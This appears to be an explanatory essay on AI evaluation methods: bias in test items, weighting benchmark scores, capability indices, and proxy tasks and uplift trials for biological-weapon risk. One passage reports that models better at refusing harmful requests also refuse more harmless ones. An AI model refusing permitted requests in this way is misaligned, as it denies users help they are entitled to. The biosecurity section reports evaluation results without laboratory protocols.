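The researchers used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. They tested an older and a newer chatbot model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They gave each model the whole test as a PDF and asked for a list of answers, repeating this 20 times to create 120 artificial students.

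On the chemistry test, students averaged about 71 percent and chatbots about 76. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance questions, while logistic regression flagged 10 on each test. To see how many flags were noise, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with random students in place of the chatbots. Logistic regression then flagged no entrance questions but kept flagging three chemistry questions, all with item-total correlations below 0.12. The team therefore recommends logistic regression, applied only to questions with a correlation of at least 0.2.

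They also report considerable disagreement between the two methods, but most of it looks like a labelling error. For all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the published results disagree on which group the question favours. Chatbots got chemistry question 22 right 24 percent of the time and students 66 percent, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list it as favouring chatbots. The logistic regression results fit the raw success rates much better.

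Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons.

| Question | Students | Chatbots | What the experts thought mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Avoiding a common misconception about dissolved salt |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Tracking a concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Applying conservation of matter to the whole experiment |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Following the rules for assigning oxidation states |
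| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Reading diagrams of particles in solution |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Reading diagrams of particles in solution |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Precise wording and a long calculation |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | A hint in the wording that gas volumes are proportional to moles |

The explanations are plausible, and the one about diagrams fits other research on chatbots and science problems. But they are weak evidence, because the experts knew which group each question favoured before they explained why. They also didn't examine any unflagged questions, some of which may have diagrams or long calculations too. Question 16 also has several steps, but there the experts credited the chatbots with keeping track of them. The published account doesn't explain the result for question 22, which the chatbots got right less often than any other question.

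The 120 artificial students are a bigger problem. Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students are. A standard formula gives the number of independent test-takers that repeated runs are worth:

effective number = total runs / (1 + (runs per model − 1) × correlation between runs)

If the correlation between runs of the same chatbot is 0.5, the 120 runs are equivalent to about 11 independent test-takers, and at 0.9 to fewer than seven. The check with random students couldn't detect this problem because those students were independent. A fairer check would have drawn six students and copied each one's answers 20 times, with a few random changes.

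The chatbots also fell into two clusters, older models with lower scores and newer ones with higher scores, so a result for "chatbots" may describe only half of them. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the newer models may have seen the questions in training. If a model has seen only some of the questions, those may show DIF. If it has seen the whole test, its total score rises too, so matching on total score hides the advantage.

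### Comparing model families

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) called the use of DIF across model families "nascent". The most thorough attempt since then is Zheng and Yang's *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026). They looked at five families of openly available models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. Most were versions that outside developers had uploaded.

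Zheng and Yang split the uploaders into two halves. Using models from the first group, they selected the half of the items with the least DIF between families, then scored the second group's models on those items. They then swapped the groups and repeated the process. They used weights to keep each benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty the same. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same length and mix.

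The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, but the order of models with close scores was less stable. The table shows how often two models from different families changed places when their original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Items with least DIF | Random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
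| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, a lead of under one point depended heavily on which items were in the test. Differences between model families explain only part of this. Pairs of models from the same family also swapped ranks about 10 percentage points more often with low-DIF items than with random items, so selecting for low DIF must change something else as well. No family gained consistently, so the results don't show that benchmarks as a whole favour any one family, such as Llama.

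The DIF seems to be real, because models from the two halves of uploaders tended to show it on the same items, but nobody knows the cause. Zheng and Yang paired each of 250 high-DIF items with a similar item from the same benchmark. They had two language models label the items for 13 features of content, such as whether they involved space or time, without indicating which items had high DIF. No yes-or-no feature passed the tests they had set in advance. The language models may have missed something subtle that a human expert would have seen. But the chemistry experts, who knew the answer, found a reason for nearly every question, and that contrast is a good argument for keeping reviewers blind.

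### What carries over to AI models

Comparing test-takers at the same overall level and treating a flag as a reason to read the item both make as much sense for AI models as for people. The statistics carry over less well, partly because there are so few models. Suppose an evaluator compares three models from each of two companies, and the first company's models all get an item right while the second's all get it wrong. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so this split would happen by chance one time in 20. Even a perfect separation barely reaches the usual significance level on one item, and a benchmark has hundreds of items. Zheng and Yang had enough models because thousands are openly available, but no one can do the same with the handful of leading models that people most want to compare.

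Item response theory doesn't avoid this problem. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions. The classical estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item statistics when there were few models or their abilities were clustered, both of which are normal in AI evaluation.

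Models also share much of their training data. If they were all trained on the same flawed explanation of a topic, or the same leaked answers, a comparison between model families will show nothing unusual, for the same reason that a bias shared by every item stays hidden.

There is also no agreement on what to match models by. If the analyst matches on a total that covers both mathematics and law, a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at law will show DIF on most mathematics items, even though nothing is wrong with the items. Zheng and Yang tried to avoid this by matching on up to 128 statistical dimensions, but when they changed how they estimated ability, the excess of reversals on the four benchmarks went from 17–29 points to 7–23. Matching on a single total may be less of a problem on MMLU. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.965 between models'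 abilities in science and technology and in other subjects, although two abilities still fit the data better than one. Matching a chatbot with a student is harder to defend, because both may get 15 questions out of 22 right, but the chatbot's 15 may be the ones without diagrams.

Translated benchmarks avoid some of this, because the same models answer every version and the groups being compared are languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models a mathematics test in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one, then looked for items whose difficulty still differed. They concluded that the differences came from particular items and not from whole languages.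 The method can't detect a translation that makes every item harder by the same amount, but it can help an evaluator decide which translations to reread first.

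## Weighting tasks and combining them into one score

Combining results into one score always gives each task a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. Take the test on which model A scored 80 in coding, 30 in laboratory planning and 50 in writing, while model B scored 60, 50 and 55. If the test has 120 coding questions and 40 on each of the other subjects, using the overall percentage of correct answers gives coding 60 percent of the weight. Coding questions may outnumber the rest only because they are easy to write and mark.

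An evaluator can remove the effect of item counts by scoring each domain separately and averaging the domain scores, but the result then depends on how the evaluator divides the domains. With three domains, splitting coding into "writing code" and "fixing code" would raise its share of the total from a third to a half. METR's time horizon uses a compromise that gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

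Experts can also set the weights. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task and gave each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). These weights don't always match what bankers notice. When bankers compared work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which was which, they preferred the higher-scoring model's work in 76 percent of the cases where they had an overall preference, but in only 52 percent when they judged formatting. Lau and colleagues then asked the bankers about checks they might have forgotten, and many admitted missing important ones. This is a reasonable argument for a written list of criteria, though asking the question that way makes bankers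 more likely to say they missed something.

Economic weights, such as the total wages paid for each kind of work, suit questions about the labour market. They would be a poor choice for a test of dangerous capabilities, because few people earn a living from the tasks of most concern.

Item response theory estimates weights from the results and gives the most weight to the items or benchmarks that best separate strong models from weak ones.

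A dimension's stated weight can also differ from its effect on the ranking. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) scores models on eight equally weighted dimensions of teamwork. All five models described as frontier models in the paper scored 100 on reporting misconduct, so that dimension adds 12.5 points to each of their totals and doesn't affect how they rank against each other.

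### The weight at which two models tie

Suppose coding gets weight w, and laboratory planning and writing share the rest equally. Model A averages 40 on those two domains and B averages 52.5, so the totals are

A = 80w + 40(1 − w)

B = 60w + 52.5(1 − w)

The totals are equal when w = 12.5 / 32.5, or about 0.385. A leads if coding counts for more than 38.5 percent, and B leads if it counts for less. This threshold is more useful than either total because readers can decide whether coding should count for more or less than that.

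For any two models, one of which is better on a chosen domain and the other on the rest,

tie point = lead on the rest / (lead on the domain + lead on the rest)

Here A leads by 20 points on coding and B leads by 12.5 points on the rest. If one model scores at least as high as the other on every task, no choice of weights can put it behind.

An evaluator should also state how the other domains share the remaining weight. The tie point rises to 50 percent if all of that weight goes to laboratory planning and falls to 20 percent if it all goes to writing. A leads in 40 percent of all possible weightings.

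On a real leaderboard, a small change in weights can reverse the order of two models. In the results of Wu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a total of 76.6, and averaging the published dimension scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives 76.5. Argon is better at handling conflict (30 against 16), and Astra is better at keeping a team on track (94 against 67). With equal weights, each dimension counts for 12.5 percent. Astra moves ahead if the weight on conflict falls below about 11.7 percent, or if the weight on keeping the team on track rises above about 12.9 percent. The two models are effectively tied, because no principle justifies choosing 12.5 percent over 13.

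### How much a weak domain should cost

The totals so far are arithmetic means, which let a strong domain make up for a weak one point for point. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a weak domain costs more:

geometric mean of n scores = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

With unequal weights, each score is raised to the power of its weight before the multiplication.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
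|---|---|---|
| A, equal weights | 53.3 | 49.3 |
| B, equal weights | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| A, 60 percent on coding | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| B, 60 percent on coding | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, teamwork | 76.6 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, teamwork | 76.5 | 67.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, teamwork | 30.8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, teamwork | 19.1 | 0 |

B loses almost nothing under the geometric mean because its scores are even. A loses about four points, and with 60 percent of the weight on coding it drops just below 60, the threshold for "dangerous" in the original example. The coding weight at which A and B tie also rises, from 38.5 percent to about 51. Argon and Astra have the same arithmetic mean, but their geometric means differ by more than four points.

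The geometric mean also has problems. A zero on any dimension makes the overall score zero, so Nemotron and gpt-oss, which both scored zero on taking initiative, tie at zero even though Nemotron did better on six of the other seven dimensions. The geometric mean is also most sensitive to the lowest scores. Astra scored 16 on handling conflict, and one more point there would raise its geometric mean about six times as much as one more point on keeping the team on track. Handling conflict also has the most debatable scoring rule, since a model gets half marks for holding firm without reaching the best agreement.

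The choice of mean should depend on how the abilities work together. If a job needs all of them, a severe weakness in one should pull the total down. If strength in one can replace strength in another, the arithmetic mean is reasonable. If a single ability is enough to cause harm, the highest score matters more than any average.

### Ten equal domains in "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

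| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Taking the domains from an older theory limits how much an evaluator's expectations about AI can shape the evaluation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones on which a system does badly. It adds that the theory's independence doesn't cover adapting the tests for machines, weighting them or certifying the result, which are new choices that evaluators should disclose.

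Hendrycks and colleagues disclose their weights, which they set equal to prioritise breadth, and call them one of many possible configurations. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so no weighting can reverse their order. But the totals depend heavily on the weights. If each domain's weight could range from 5 to 15 percent, GPT-5's total could be anything from 43.5 to 70.5.

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the domains are divided. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory. If they counted as one domain out of eight, GPT-5 would score about 65 instead of 57, while GPT-4 would rise only from 27 to 29. Psychological theory may justify separating the three in people, but that doesn't justify making memory 30 percent of a machine's score.

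Critics have mostly objected that the total lets strengths offset weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points from the two combined, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the domain scores alongside the total.

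*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the totals using means that penalise weak domains increasingly heavily. GPT-5 scores 58 on the arithmetic mean (a point above the published total), 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the stricter harmonic mean. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a constant, in effect a millionth of full marks. A floor of 1 percent would have given about 39, so the geometric score depends more on this arbitrary constant than on most of GPT-5's abilities.

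Fourati prefers an average over the whole range of means, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. He notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were roughly 10 to 18 percent depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2's percentages depend on its designers' search for tasks that AI found hard. His warning about memory is better founded. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 percent, the arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while his geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Which change is more accurate depends on how much the missing memory limits GPT-5's other abilities, which no averaging formula can determine.

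The zero for memory storage itself depends on how that ability is defined. Developers compensate for a model's lack of lasting memory with very long inputs or a search tool, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as workarounds that hide the weakness. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that there is no clear rule for telling a workaround from a genuine ability. It adds that people could live for a century alongside systems that are obviously AGI but still fail this test.

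A system needs full marks in every domain to score 100, whichever mean or weights are used. For a system below 100, the weights determine how far away it appears to be, and people quote that distance.

### The Intelligence Index and a change of components

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind GDPval-AA, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines about ten benchmarks into one number. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped the mathematics test AIME 2025, the coding test LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro because leading models had little room left to improve on them. It added GDPval-AA, CritPt (a set of research-level physics problems) and AA-Omniscience (a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers). It also sorted the benchmarks into four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general, and scientific reasoning.

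The top score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had become worse. Replacing a few tests can cause a fall of that size. Suppose a model averages 65 on seven of ten equally weighted tests and 90 on the other three, for an overall score of 72.5. Replacing those three with harder tests on which it averages 15 lowers the overall score to 50.

It is sensible to replace benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models, and Artificial Analysis announced its changes. But the new version measures something different, because it gives more credit for office work and for admitting ignorance, and less for exam questions. To separate progress from the change of test, someone has to score the same models on both versions, as with IQ tests that get new norms.

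### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI built an index that is meant to survive such changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They treat each benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question, and estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

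C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that minimized the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

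GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for GPT-5. Two models can be compared without being run on the same benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks. Epoch AI can therefore add a new benchmark without starting the scale again.

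Nobody assigns weights in this method, but it has them. A small change in a model's score on a benchmark moves its estimated capability roughly in proportion to

α × score × (1 − score)

If two benchmarks have equal slopes, a point gained at 50 percent counts about five times as much as a point gained at 95 percent. Saturated benchmarks therefore gradually lose influence on the combined score without anyone having to remove them, which is an advantage.

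The collection of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even if the answers stayed the same. The collection includes at least four mathematics tests, and they think it probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

They checked how much this mattered by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The leading models' estimated rate of improvement had a median of 0.54 units a year and mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This is good evidence that no handful of benchmarks drives the trend. But the check can't reveal a bias shared by the whole collection, such as the absence of any benchmark for some ability, because every random subset has the same bias.

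Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. They compared nine recent benchmarks whose results a major developer had published at least once with ten that no major developer had reported. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported. Random splits of the benchmarks often produce a difference that large, so the result isn't good evidence of tuning. But a comparison of only 19 benchmarks is too weak to rule tuning out, and 0.12 units is nearly the whole gap between GPT-5 and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

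A single capability number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that a second dimension explained much of what the general one did not. This second dimension, called "Claudiness", reflects strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

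### When weights hardly matter

If models that do well on one part of a test also do well on the others, almost any weighting will put them in the same order. Lau and colleagues tested this by replacing their weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with equal weights, with a milder scale (1, 2, 4 and 6) and with a much steeper one (1, 9, 25 and 100). They also tripled the weight of each of the six categories of criteria, such as technical correctness or presentation, one at a time.

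They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Nine models make 36 pairs, so swapping two adjacent models gives (35 − 1) / 36, or 0.944.

Tau never fell below 0.944. Four of the nine schemes left the ranking unchanged, and the other five only swapped the models in third and fourth place, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 53.6 and 53.2 under the original weights. GPT-5.4 came first under every scheme, so the choice of weights doesn't affect which of these models ranks best at banking work.

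### Stable rankings, unstable verdicts

The reweighting test by Lau and colleagues compared rankings and didn't cover the pass rate, so it doesn't show whether different weights would change how often a model's work counts as good enough. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which a model scores at least 80 percent. They chose 80 because that cut-off best predicted which work bankers would accept with light edits at most. GPT-5.4 passed 16 percent of the tasks.

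In a hypothetical task with 20 critical criteria and 100 that are merely nice to have, a model meets all 100 but only 14 of the critical ones.

| Weights (nice to have / critical) | Score | Verdict at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 95% | Pass |
| 1 / 10 (the original weights) | 80% | Pass |
| 1 / 100 | 71% | Fail |

If every model's work follows this pattern, reweighting could leave the ranking intact and still turn most passes into failures.

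The rule for combining criteria makes an even larger difference. GPT-5.4 scored about 58 percent on average but met every critical criterion on only 2 percent of the tasks. In an average, a tidy layout can make up for a wrong valuation, though it would not for a client. When bankers rated a sample of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they judged none of it ready to send as it was.

An evaluator who reports a verdict should therefore check whether it holds under other weights. For a dangerous capability, knowing that the ranking of models stays the same is little help if the required safeguards depend on an absolute score.

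### Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

Rankings change little when tasks are reweighted because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. One explanation is that models have a general ability, similar to the general intelligence that psychologists infer from people's test results. Zhu found a single dominant factor in the Artificial Analysis leaderboard scores, though it was closely correlated with the models' release dates.

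Desai and colleagues found further evidence in a much wider collection of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, then set aside eight because models' scores were bunched together or answer formatting had distorted the results. If knowledge and reasoning were distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Summarisation was the only capability concept that was distinct from the others.

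Desai and colleagues found the same thing in the answers to individual questions. They predicted whether a model would get a question right, giving the model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction, separate scores improved predictions by only 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark. The improvement was 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, so reasoning benchmarks differed slightly more from one another than from knowledge benchmarks.

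This doesn't show that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the dominant general dimension before comparing concepts, so smaller, distinct abilities could lie underneath it. Their models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and very unequal test-takers make any set of tests look alike. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general part and an independent specific part, which varies by 5 points (one standard deviation). The correlation between two benchmarks is then

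general variance / (general variance + specific variance)

If the general part varies by 20 points across all models, the correlation is 400 / 425, or 0.94. Among the leading models it may vary by only 3 points, which lowers the correlation to 9 / 34, or 0.26. Weights that hardly matter across all models can then decide which model ranks first. Wu and colleagues found that general capability predicted much of a model's teamwork score, but the scores of models with nearly equal capability still differed by up to 11 points.

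The general factor may also partly reflect which benchmarks people have gathered. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) and found that sharing a scoring format mattered about twice as much as sharing a concept in making two benchmarks rank models alike. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal benchmarks with free-form answers. A collection of mostly multiple-choice tests could therefore produce a strong common factor that is partly skill at multiple choice.

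Safety benchmarks did not follow this pattern. Many that were meant to measure the same concept correlated weakly or even negatively with each other, perhaps because a word like "bias" covers several different things. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Suppose one model scores 95 on refusing harmful requests and 50 on answering harmless ones, while another scores 70 and 85. In a "safety score" that averages the two tests, they tie when refusal has about 58 percent of the weight, so the choice of weights determines which model ranks higher.

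## Choosing tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability

An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon can't ask volunteers to make one, so the evaluator has to use a proxy task, a safer or cheaper task that stands in for the dangerous capability. For example, the model might answer questions about laboratory work or help a beginner grow harmless cells.

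Evaluators usually want to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it. The comparison group normally has the internet but no AI. Researchers often call a study that measures uplift an "uplift study". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids informal labels like this as main terms because they don't specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates, or the direction of the effect. Two studies can both report uplift but measure quite different things.

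### From quiz questions to the laboratory

Proxy tasks form a ladder from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic.

| Proxy task | How it works | Result it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A model answers questions from textbooks or research | Alarm, because models soon match experts |
| Planning | A model, or a person using one, writes a laboratory procedure | Alarm, because nobody has to carry out the plan |
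| Troubleshooting | A model works out what went wrong in an experiment | Alarm, though models take longer to master it |
| Trial at a computer | Novices solve biology problems with or without AI | Large gains, because the AI can often answer alone |
| Trial in a laboratory | Novices do practical work with or without AI | Reassurance, because few people succeed either way |

Cost explains much of what evaluators choose. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build, while a laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions, according to *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one such trial a year, but not one for every new model.

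In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked questions made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already scored near the maximum on two of the three most common question sets. Some of the questions were also poor stand-ins for real work. One set inserts errors into published procedures and asks the model to find them, but a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous".

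The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on planning and troubleshooting in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (95 percent interval 2.8 to 7.9). On troubleshooting questions, the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than human experts, who scored 44 percent. To check its marking, AISI had some of the written procedures tried in a laboratory, which most tests of planning do not do. But a beginner may still fail at a procedure that a trained scientist could carry out.

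### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known attempt to bring written questions closer to practical work. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with university researchers. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped write the test's 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test, the highest score when Ho and Berg wrote.

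They considered it much more informative than the other common question sets because it targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It doesn't test physical skills such as handling equipment. The comparison involved no laboratory work, although Chow's article introducing it to the public was titled *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

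The scoring rule also affects how large the gap looks. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose a question has five statements and the test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who judges 75 percent of statements correctly will get about 24 percent of the questions right, and someone who judges 85 percent correctly will get about 44 percent. A ten-point advantage in accuracy on individual statements nearly doubles the score. o3 probably knew more than the experts about these questions, but not necessarily twice as much.

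Developers can also change the test by using only part of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 questions that need no images, out of the 279 in its version of the test. It tells readers not to treat these results as results on the whole test, but it places Beam among the best models on "risk-relevant virology knowledge".

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. The eight sets of tasks included the VCT. Ten people with backgrounds such as film, English and psychology answered the question sets, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it.

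The reported finding that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the 4.16 figure as if it were a ratio of accuracies.

| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
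|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | no data |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | no data |

The gains on the question sets are too large to dismiss, even with only ten participants. The comparison with experts is weaker because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90. The extra time may explain why novices with AI overtook the experts. It can't explain the gain from AI, since novices without AI had the same 90 minutes and still did badly.

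AI made no clear difference on the long virology task. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the work that AI would have helped with. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help. The main cause is unclear, but giving out the paper may have determined whether the trial found any uplift.

AI models working alone often outscore novices using AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3 percent. When a model can answer a question by itself, a person using it mostly needs to recognise the right answer and pass it on, so this kind of trial is close to a test of the model's knowledge.

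### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran for the research non-profit Active Site. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants worked without a teacher in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from scratch, and the virus they produced can't reproduce on its own. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

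The figures below come from the trial paper and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The team had registered success at all three core tasks as its main outcome. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of 76 without it, a success ratio of 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 2.62). One more success in the AI group would have tied the counts. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, but these results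 aren't independent, because the same people took the steps in sequence.

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers expected AI to help a lot, so they ran a trial too small to detect moderate help reliably, and this produced a result that sounds reassuring.

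### How both trials can be right

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the trials. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, about 23 percent of the AI group (17 or 18 people) would have succeeded, instead of the four who did. But the trials measured different things, and AI can help people much more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

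Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of having a sound plan from 20 to 60 percent, and a novice with a sound plan can carry it out one time in ten. A test of planning would show a gain of 40 percentage points. In the laboratory, success would rise from 2 to 6 percent, or from about two people to about five in a group of 77. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Flawed plans were an obstacle as well as lack of hand skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reexamined the DNA task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They report that the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones, and according to their notebooks only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of the 56 finished, so the success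 rate among those who had a chance was 41 percent. The original rate of 21 percent had made practical skill look like the main barrier.

This leaves more room for better AI to help. If all 60 people who asked for any materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That is 32 percent of the AI group, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models would do.

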